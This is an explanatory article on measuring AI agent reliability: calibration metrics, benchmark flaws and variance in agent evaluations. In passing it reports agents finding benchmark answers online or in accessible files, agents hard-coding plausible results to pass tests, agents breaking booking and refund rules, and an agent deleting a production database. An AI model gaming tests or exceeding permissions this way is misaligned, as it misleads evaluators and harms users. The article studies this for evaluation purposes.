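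The difference between the two OpenAI models also depends on the benchmark. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.81 to 0.88, but discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.76. On τ-bench, calibration rose from 0.73 to 0.89 and discrimination from 0.57 to 0.72. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that replies from the simulated customer may help an agent judge whether it has succeeded, feedback that a web search does not provide.

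### Fewer violations, but not always mild ones

A GPT-4o judge read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. Recent models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, Princeton recorded at least one violation in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models. Hardly any agent broke a rule on GAIA, where the rules were different and answering questions gave agents fewer chances to do harm.

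Rabanser and colleagues say that most violations were of low or moderate severity, but their dashboard shows higher average severity for some models. GPT-5.5's violations on τ-bench had an average severity weight of 0.60, between the medium weight of 0.5 and the high weight of 1. That average comes from about five violations, each judged by one model. Rabanser and colleagues list using a model as judge among their limitations and want to add human checks.

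### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

Errors in a benchmark can look like errors by an agent. Of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had problems. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 tasks lists these problems: wrong passenger details, answers that broke the airline's policy, and requests for dates that had already passed.

Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability and safety for almost all agents in the preprint. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration score of 0.68 on all 50 tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 67.7% and 0.81 on the 26 verified tasks. An agent that correctly solves a task and says it is confident will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

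Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. Outcome consistency should change less because (2p − 1)² stays the same if all successes and failures are swapped. A wrong answer key can therefore make a reliable agent appear to fail reliably without lowering its consistency score. This makes consistency useful when testers doubt the key, but a high score is no evidence that the key is right.

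The Princeton team found three ways in which agents could reach GAIA's answers during a test: the answers were in a file that the agent could open, the file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases, agents went straight to an online copy. The team also found that a missing software component made agents fail every task with an Excel file. Such a failure repeats on every run, so it lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency.

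The team blocked these routes before producing the final results. Agents that look up an answer may also seem unusually robust, because rewording a question doesn't change the answer in the file. Robustness scores from other GAIA tests are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers blocked the same routes.

### Limits on what the study covers

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could. They warn that this may overstate the consistency of agents that need a higher setting to reach their best accuracy. They could not change the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so they ran these at the suppliers' default settings. The reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench, though the difference in settings may have hidden some of their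 advantage.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that tests of severity and rewording could have exposed the weakness behind Replit's deletion of a production database, and that tests of calibration and consistency could have exposed the weakness in New York City's chatbot. This is plausible but unproven, because they matched the metrics to failures they already knew about. A test can reveal a dangerous deletion only if its tasks give the agent a chance to delete something.

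The newest model on the dashboard is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Princeton had not evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final results. In their essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues announced plans for a reliability index, which could show whether later models follow the same trend.

### Will capable models be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues think separate measures of reliability will remain necessary as models improve. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would not need them, but they expect models to stay well short of that for the foreseeable future because researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks.

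The point about harder benchmarks applies more to research than to practical use. A parking office's refund requests don't get harder each year, so an agent could become nearly perfect at handling them while models still struggle with new benchmarks. The objection may eventually be right for narrow jobs.

The study's data also support the objection more than its headline suggests. On the dashboard, the six most accurate agents also have the six highest overall reliability scores, and the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. But accuracy correlates much more strongly with predictability (about 0.93) than with consistency (0.54) or robustness (0.31). These figures are rough because they come from only 15 agents, several of them closely related. They suggest that a buyer who knows only an agent's accuracy can guess its overall reliability rank fairly well, but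 not how it will respond to rewording or faults.

The claim that reliability "lags" accuracy is harder to assess. Average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the agents, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The range for reliability is narrower partly because of the formulas, since most robustness scores are close to their maximum and even a very weak agent can be consistent. A ten-point rise in accuracy and a 0.03 rise in reliability have no common unit, so the numbers alone can't show which matters more to a user.

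### When consistency is unwelcome

Another objection is that consistency is not always good, as in the earlier example of a brainstorming tool. An agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent. Rewarding consistency during training could also discourage a model from exploring new strategies. Rabanser and colleagues accept these points, so they let users reweight or drop parts of the score.

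They also argue that the required level of reliability depends on how independently an agent acts. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can get good use out of an assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks, but the same assistant may be unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

Choosing which properties count toward an overall score is sensible within one application, but it makes applications harder to compare. If a design studio leaves out consistency and a parking office includes it, their overall scores measure different things. They can still compare their agents on a single property, such as robustness to rewording, if both publish accuracy on the original and reworded inputs and used paraphrases of similar difficulty.

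## Measuring whether confidence predicts success

Suppose the city tries two parking agents on the same 1,000 requests. The first gets 900 right and gives no useful sign of which ones it got wrong. The second gets 880 right but marks 150 requests as doubtful, and 100 of its 120 errors are among them. If a clerk takes over those 150 and handles them correctly, 20 errors remain. A clerk who takes over 150 of the first agent's requests has to pick them at random and will catch about 15 errors, so about 85 remain. For the same clerk time, the less accurate agent leaves less than a quarter as many mistakes.

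The second agent is more useful because its confidence is usually lower when it is wrong. Researchers mostly use three measures of how well confidence predicts success, and these can give conflicting results for the same system.

### Three measures on the same eight requests

In this invented example, an agent states how likely it is to have handled each of eight requests correctly. The last column is the squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

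| Request | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Success | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Success | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Success | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Failure | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | Success | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | Failure | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.4 | Success | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.4 | Failure | 0.16 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares confidence with the success rate. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and calculates

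ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. The four requests at 0.9 had a success rate of 0.75, a gap of 0.15. The gaps at 0.7 and 0.4 are 0.20 and 0.10. The ECE is therefore (4/8 × 0.15) + (2/8 × 0.20) + (2/8 × 0.10) = 0.15.

The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of successes above each confidence threshold against the share of failures above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Five successes and three failures make 15 pairs. The success has higher confidence in seven of them and ties in five, so the AUROC is 9.5/15 ≈ 0.63.

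The *Brier score* is the average of the last column, 1.94/8 = 0.24. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower ECE and Brier scores are better, but Princeton subtracts each from 1, so its calibration and predictability scores rise as the agent improves.

How ties are counted matters because models' stated confidence is often one of the same few numbers. A tie counts as half on Princeton's methodology page but as zero in the formula in the paper by Rabanser and colleagues. With the paper's formula, the eight requests score 0.47 instead of 0.63, and an agent whose stated confidence never changes scores 0 instead of 0.5.

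A system can do perfectly on one measure and badly on another. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes a classifier that assigns 0.52 to every positive image and 0.51 to every negative one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, because any threshold between the two scores separates the groups without error. But anyone who read the scores as probabilities would think each image was about equally likely to be positive or negative.

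### The same skill gets different Brier scores

A system that always states its average success rate, p, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Its Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 if it succeeds half the time and 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The second score looks much better, although neither system gives any information about individual cases.

The *Brier skill score* corrects for this by comparing a system with a naive one, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) explains. If the naive system always states the average, the formula is

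skill = 1 − Brier score / (p(1 − p)).

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than stating the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| System | Success rate | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states its average | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always states its average | 90% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Varies its confidence | 50% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Varies its confidence | 90% | 0.08 | 0.11 |

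The last system has the lowest Brier score in the table, but its confidence is much less informative than that of the system above it. The agent with eight requests has a skill score of −0.03 because its overconfidence outweighs its modest discrimination. Its skill score would be 0.07 if it stated 0.75 whenever it now states 0.9, and 0.5 whenever it now states 0.7 or 0.4.

The correction can reverse a published comparison. GPT-5.5 seems more predictable on τ-bench than on GAIA (0.84 against 0.80), but its skill score, which accounts for its higher accuracy on τ-bench, is only about 0.02 on τ-bench, against 0.14 on GAIA. On the airline tasks, therefore, its stated confidence predicted success hardly better than its average success rate did.

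Medical researchers have the same problem with diseases of different frequency. In simulations in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025), a biased model for osteoporosis had a median Brier score of 0.064, and a perfect model for smoking had one of 0.168. (A perfect model here gives the right probabilities, so it still can't know each outcome.)

Skill scores have limits too. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) finds a scaled Brier score useful for comparing conditions with different prevalence, but less useful for comparing methods within one condition. With very small samples and rare events, the scaled and raw scores ranked different methods best. Neither score reflects that some errors are worse than others.

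Base rates also affect whether a model's probabilities stay accurate in a new setting. According to *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, disease is often more common in study samples than in the general population. Suppose a model is well calibrated on a test set in which 20% of patients have a disease, and it gives one patient a 50% chance of having it. In a population where 2% have the disease, the same scan implies a chance of only about 7.5%. The model's AUROC could be the same in both groups.

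### Accuracy also changes calibration error

If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a, its expected calibration error (ECE) is |a − q|. Suppose two models always state 95% confidence. A model with 60% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.35, and one with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.05, although both express confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* to argue that raw calibration scores favour accurate models. Across 40 comparisons of open models, the further one model led in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67).

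To compare models fairly, they reweight the more accurate model's answers until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. To lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, they give each right answer a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and each wrong answer 0.4/0.1 = 4. The two models that always state 95% then have the same ECE. They also tried comparing the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and asking both models to rate the same pool of answers. The original ranking stayed the same in all three checks in only 28% of 120 cases.

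The reweighted ranking measures less than it appears to, because reweighting can introduce calibration error. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90%, and another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but after reweighting to 60% accuracy, the first has an ECE of 0.30 and the second still has 0. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the reweighting itself. Buyers who want to know whether "90%" means 90% on their own tasks should still check the raw ECE, alongside accuracy.

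### How many bins?

Changing the number of bins can change the ECE even when the predictions stay the same. With a single bin, the eight requests have an ECE of 0.10 instead of 0.15, because underconfidence at 0.4 cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. If the eight confidence values differed slightly and very narrow bins separated them all, each bin's accuracy would be 0 or 1 and the ECE would be about 0.40. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that fewer bins increase bias and more bins increase variance.

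*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias is negligible only when there are few bins relative to samples. It cites a proposal to set the number of bins in proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so that doubling the bins requires eight times as many samples. By that standard, ten bins are a lot for a benchmark of 26 tasks.

The effect of the number of bins on ECE varies. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly stated 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a boundary moved many answers into a different bin. In image segmentation, where a model labels each pixel, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that ECE changed little between 20 and 50 bins for most calibration methods, and the methods kept their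 ranking. Pixels probably give a more even spread of confidence and far more data. Bin choice is potentially a serious problem for small agent benchmarks, though a minor one for large tests.

### Easy and hard tasks change the AUROC

The AUROC depends on the mix of tasks, but not on bins or on the success rate alone. Suppose a parking agent succeeds on 99% of address changes and 50% of disputed fines. It states 99% confidence for every address change and 50% for every dispute, and can't tell good answers from bad ones within either group.

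If half the requests are disputes, the agent's AUROC is 0.82, but on address changes alone or disputes alone it is 0.50. The agent is the same in all three tests and perfectly calibrated in each. A high AUROC may therefore mean only that a test mixes obviously easy tasks with obviously hard ones. Benchmarks whose designers removed the easy tasks will tend to give lower scores. When a hospital tests a model on healthy volunteers and severely ill patients, the mix can raise the AUROC in the same way. Separate scores for each level of difficulty would help if researchers in different domains could agree on what counts as difficult.

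### Letting the system decline

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to someone else. To compare thresholds, testers sort the cases from highest to lowest confidence and plot the error rate among answered cases against coverage, the share of cases answered.

The table shows points along this curve for a hypothetical system handling 1,000 cases. It assumes that a person handles every referred case correctly, and it sets the cost of one referral at 1.

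| Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Cost if an error costs 4 referrals | Cost if an error costs 100 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 400 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 54 | 6% | 316 | 5,500 |
| 80% | 24 | 3% | 296 | 2,600 |
| 60% | 6 | 1% | 424 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.25% | 604 | 700 |

A parking office might be in the first situation, since a wrong refund costs perhaps four times as much as a clerk's time. Of these options, it should let the system answer 80% of cases. For a hospital where an error is as bad as 100 extra readings by a radiologist, 40% is the best of the five. In general, the system should answer if the chance of an error times the resulting loss is less than the loss from a referral. If its confidence is well calibrated, it should therefore answer when its confidence is above 75% at the parking office and above 99% at the hospital.

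A shuttle can decline a trip in heavy snow before it sets off, but halfway across a junction its only way to decline may be to stop, which can itself be dangerous.

Some testers summarise the curve by its average error, the *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC). AURC depends on accuracy, because a system with random confidence has an AURC equal to its overall error rate. Princeton adjusts for this by taking the difference between the system's AURC and that of a perfect ordering, then dividing it by the same difference for a random ordering. The adjusted score is better for comparisons, though it still averages over thresholds that a given buyer would never use. The error rate at the buyer's own threshold is more informative, but that threshold will differ between domains.

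### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give a system no reason to decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep stating plausible falsehoods partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give partial credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer containing an invented fact.

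"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence target t in the instructions, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The parking office's 75% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 3 points, and the hospital's 99% threshold to a penalty of 99.

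Kalai and colleagues want such targets added to existing benchmarks, because a few specialised tests of hallucination can't offset the many that reward guessing. They accept that the ideal penalty depends on the application, but think a stated target is useful even if somewhat arbitrary. Some evidence suggests that incentives work in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

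### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, does deduct points. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its net score as

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so declined and partly right answers count as zero. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39% against 36%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right.

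In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy and corrects faulty ones. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Most models score lower on this version than on the original, so the rise in net score from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the progress since 2025.

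The two figures for Fable 5.2 imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest such "hallucination rate", 4%. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

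Deducting one point per wrong answer amounts to a confidence target of 50%. With the same answers, Fable 5.2 would score about 43 under the parking office's penalty of 3 and about −29 under a penalty of 9. A model that never answered would score 0 under any penalty, which would have placed it fourth at the launch. The original instructions told models to answer only if confident and said that declining was better than being wrong, but they didn't specify how confident a model had to be. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the instructions stated a higher target.

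Combining the results differently can reward a model for declining a question it would have answered correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 90. If it had answered one of the declined questions correctly, its accuracy would be 0.1 percentage points higher, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 120/210 to 120/209. With these weights, the extra right answer would slightly lower the combined score.

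### Where the confidence figure comes from

All of these measures need a confidence figure for each answer, and testers have three main ways to get one. They can read the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer, ask the model to state its confidence, or run it several times and see how often the answers agree. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 variants of these approaches on medical consultations: 10 based on output probabilities, 13 on agreement and four on stated confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds a further signal, hedging words such as "probably".

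Asking a model to state its confidence takes little compute and works with any model that can follow instructions, but the stated confidence is often too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate themselves after finishing each task. A clerk can use such ratings to decide which refunds to check, but they come too late to stop an agent from issuing a wrong one.

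The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt under which they measured the answer's probability. The average probability rose from 0.15 after the bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer, and its average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so on average it was the better predictor with the bare question and the worse one with the original prompt. The better method clearly changed with the prompt in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

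Kim and Kang conclude that a threshold set under one prompt does not carry over to another. They tested short factual questions in English, mostly on small models, so the size of the effect may differ for long agent tasks.

Measuring agreement across samples requires repeated runs, as *CLSGen* (2026) points out. An agent that issues refunds would also need a copy of the payments system for the extra runs, or it would pay drivers several times. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes consistently. The parking agent in the first section refunded the wrong amount for every double payment. If it chose the same wrong amount in every repeated run, its measured confidence in those refunds would have been 100%.

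The same name can refer to different ways of measuring confidence. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), "self-consistency" is the share of samples that match an answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it is the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer. If three of four samples agree and each states 95%, the first method gives 75% and the second gives 95%. The second study also grades the majority answer instead of a single answer, so its method can change accuracy as well as confidence.

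The methods are related, since in the same study a training technique designed for stated confidence also improved the other two kinds. It reduced the ECE under self-consistency from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar types of question. But changing the method can change the score as much as changing the system, so results from different methods should not appear in the same table.

A comparison across domains is likely to mix methods of measuring confidence. An image classifier for chest scans usually produces a probability with each reading, while a parking agent built on a closed model may offer only stated confidence. If the city found an ECE of 0.05 for the classifier and 0.15 for the agent, it couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the method. It could ask both vendors for agreement across repeated runs, but a classifier that always gives the same reading for the same scan would appear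 certain every time. A fairer test would be to have each system pass the same share of its cases to staff, starting with the least confident, and count the errors among the rest. Each system would only have to rank its cases by confidence, so "90%" wouldn't need to mean the same thing for both.

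## Why benchmark results do not carry from one domain to another

Testers can measure consistency, robustness and calibration only on a particular set of tasks, and they usually choose those tasks with one kind of work in mind. The city could therefore test each of its three systems on a separate, well-made benchmark and still have no way to compare the scores.

### How developers build a benchmark

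The developer of a benchmark chooses a property to measure, a sample of tasks, an environment, a grader and a scaffold. For the city's three systems, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | Parking agent | Diagnostic model | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Correct refunds under city rules | Detection of disease | Safe driving on a route |
| Tasks | Past requests from drivers | Scans with known diagnoses | Traffic situations |
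| Environment | Copy of the fines register | Images from certain scanners | Streets, weather, other road users |
| Grader | Comparison with the correct database entries | Radiologists or biopsy results | Count of crashes and broken traffic rules |
| Scaffold or its equivalent | Prompts and tools | Image-processing software | Sensors and control software |

The choice of property raises the question of *construct validity*, how far a score is evidence about the property the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined the property, but 48% of those definitions were contested. "Reliability" would also count as contested, given the conflicting definitions in the first section.

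Next, the developer samples tasks from all those that could show the property. Developers relied entirely on easily obtained datasets in 12% of the articles, and partly in another 27%. They used any random sampling in only 17%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Pupils sit it without calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger ones.

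The test environment determines how much of the job the agent has to do. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tests the same agents in environments built for single tasks and in a fuller simulated company. Agents scored higher in the single-task environments on seven of eight tasks. In the simulated company, 175 checks failed because the agent never reached the evidence it needed, compared with 63 in the single-task environments. Finding the right file is a large part of many office jobs, and a single-task environment removes much of that work. The best agent also changed with the environment on three tasks, though the samples were small.

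The grading method limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some answers, while 13% used human ratings. Exact matching can check the amount of a refund but not whether a letter to an angry driver is clear and polite. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine national governments and the European Union), warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. Language models can grade open-ended answers, but their quality as judges varies. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 30 scenarios from an industrial benchmark, agreement involving a model judge reached 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while human experts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.82.

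The scaffold can matter as much as the model. On *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, Kimi K3 scored 76.0 in one scaffold and 69.4 in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied several parts of an agent's set-up on four tasks. On all four, the information the agent received about the task had a larger effect than the choice of model. A vendor who writes better instructions for the parking agent may gain more than one who buys a stronger model, but those instructions would be useless for reading scans.

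### How much evidence developers give for validity

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024. They used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189 and a language model to narrow them further to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept 445. Of these, 53% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Only 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

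The last figure is worrying for anyone who wants to rank systems, though *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that it doesn't mean every reported difference is noise. The figures that depend on judgement are somewhat uncertain. When two experts reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also ends in 2024, before many of the current agent benchmarks appeared.

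Better validity would make each score more meaningful within its own domain, but it wouldn't make scores comparable across domains. Even a perfectly valid test of refunds, for example, would measure only how well a system handles refunds.

### Faulty questions hide rare failures

A few faulty questions do little harm when a benchmark is used to separate a model that scores 40% from one that scores 70%, but much more when it is used to find out whether a system fails 1% of the time. Suppose 9% of the questions are faulty and every model is marked wrong on them. A system that never fails on a sound question scores 91%, and one that fails on 1% of sound questions scores 90.1%. The difference is easy to miss, and most of the apparent failures come from the faulty questions.

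Error rates of this size are common. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand any question that at least one model got wrong. The resulting count of faults is a minimum, because this method misses questions where all the models agree with a wrong answer key.

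Researchers removed 662 of 3,662 questions (about 18%) as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. More than half of these came from one set of questions about photographs, and without that set the share was about 10%. In the sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 of 300 questions and corrected the answer to one more. One of the questions gives the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. The paper's introduction puts the GSM8K error rate at 5%, but its table puts it at 9%.

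The share of questions removed ranged from zero on two logic benchmarks to 59% on the photographs. A score of 95% can therefore be nearly perfect on one benchmark and leave many real failures on another. The same problem affected the airline tasks in τ-bench, where wrong answer keys made agents look overconfident.

According to Vendrow and colleagues, nobody had cleaned these benchmarks earlier because developers move on to harder ones. Developers usually create a benchmark when models score below 50% on it. Once scores level off at 90% to 95%, they attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions and stop using it. The field therefore tends to drop a benchmark just before it could measure the last few per cent, which would interest a hospital or a bank most.

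The cleaned versions, which Vendrow and colleagues call "platinum benchmarks", showed that some of the remaining errors were the models' own mistakes. On most of the 15 benchmarks, none of the leading models of January 2025 scored 100%. Newer models probably no longer make many of these mistakes. Even a clean benchmark needs enough questions to detect rare failures. A perfect score on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions would rule out only failure rates above about 1.1%, even for school mathematics.

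### Varying the model, the scaffold and the benchmark

Until recently, few results made it possible to separate a model's effect from its scaffold's. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The study used 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

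The team compared models while keeping the benchmark and scaffold fixed. No model was the best choice on every benchmark. For each benchmark, the team listed the agents with the best accuracy for their cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the list for seven benchmarks, GPT-5 for four and DeepSeek R1 for none. Setting models to reason for longer did not reliably improve accuracy, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date, but the variation between benchmarks may well persist.

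Changing the scaffold also had large effects. Agents were more accurate with a scaffold built for the benchmark than with a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. A tester who used only one of these two scaffolds could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which company's models were better at using websites.

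In the study, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 on Online Mind2Web and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because the models also differed and had different prices. In the main results, only three of the nine benchmarks have scores for two scaffolds.

Moving to another benchmark changes the cost, the obstacles and the rules at the same time. An evaluation cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive. On the three benchmarks checked for obstacles, agents met at least one barrier, such as a crashed browser or missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. On AssistantBench, a web benchmark, agents are told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because its confidence was low. This lowers its accuracy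 score, although a hospital might want an agent to behave this way. Web benchmarks also give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details.

Some scores didn't measure the intended skill. The team found eight cases in which agents on AssistantBench had found the benchmark's answers online, and agents on two other benchmarks sometimes hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests. One scaffold for τ-bench contained examples from the benchmark, so the team excluded its results.

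### When an agent only suits the tasks

An agent can lead a benchmark because it is better in general or because the benchmark contains many tasks that suit it. In this invented example, the success rates are exact and chance plays no part:

| Kind of request | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address change | 95% | 85% | +10 |
| Payment plan | 85% | 75% | +10 |
| Disputed fine | 60% | 70% | −10 |
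| Double payment | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 0 |

If address changes and payment plans, in equal numbers, make up 80% of a benchmark's tasks, agent A scores 82% and agent B scores 76%. If they make up only 20%, A scores 58% and B scores 64%. Both results are correct, but neither shows that one agent is better overall.

Statisticians describe this with *variance components*. Each success rate in the table is the sum of the overall average, an effect of the agent, an effect of the kind of task, and an agent-by-task interaction. For A on address changes, this is 70 + 0 + 20 + 5 = 95. Squaring each type of effect and averaging over the table gives its variance:

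| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0 | 0% |
| Kind of task | 287.5 | 92% |
| Agent-by-task interaction | 25 | 8% |

Testing more address changes would give a more precise estimate of A's lead on them but would not reduce the interaction. The tester needs more kinds of request, in roughly the proportions that the office receives them. Pan and colleagues recommend this sort of analysis to check whether an apparent difference between agents is really an interaction with the tasks. They cite Srinivasan's *Deployment Decision Reliability* (2026), which uses it to decide how large an evaluation of long agent tasks should be.

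The largest component in the table is task difficulty. It cancels out when A and B do the same tasks, because an unusually hard benchmark lowers both scores. The parking agent and the diagnostic model never do the same tasks, so difficulty doesn't cancel out. If one scores 85% and the other 94%, the gap may come entirely from one test being harder than the other. This is probably the most basic reason benchmark scores do not carry between domains, and adding more tasks to each test wouldn't remove it.

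### More tasks or more scaffolds?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated variance components for agent benchmarks, using 29,923 runs from a later version of the HAL data. They use "reliability" in the psychometric sense, for how well a ranking would hold up under new test conditions. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the formula is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(ts)),

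where M is the variance between models, MT the model-by-task interaction, MS the model-by-scaffold interaction and R the remaining variation. The number of tasks is t and the number of scaffolds is s. With invented values of M = 1, MT = 2, MS = 1 and R = 4, the results are as follows:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.49 |
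| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 0.71 |

With one scaffold, adding tasks can never raise the reliability above 0.50, because each model's advantage or disadvantage in that scaffold doesn't average out.

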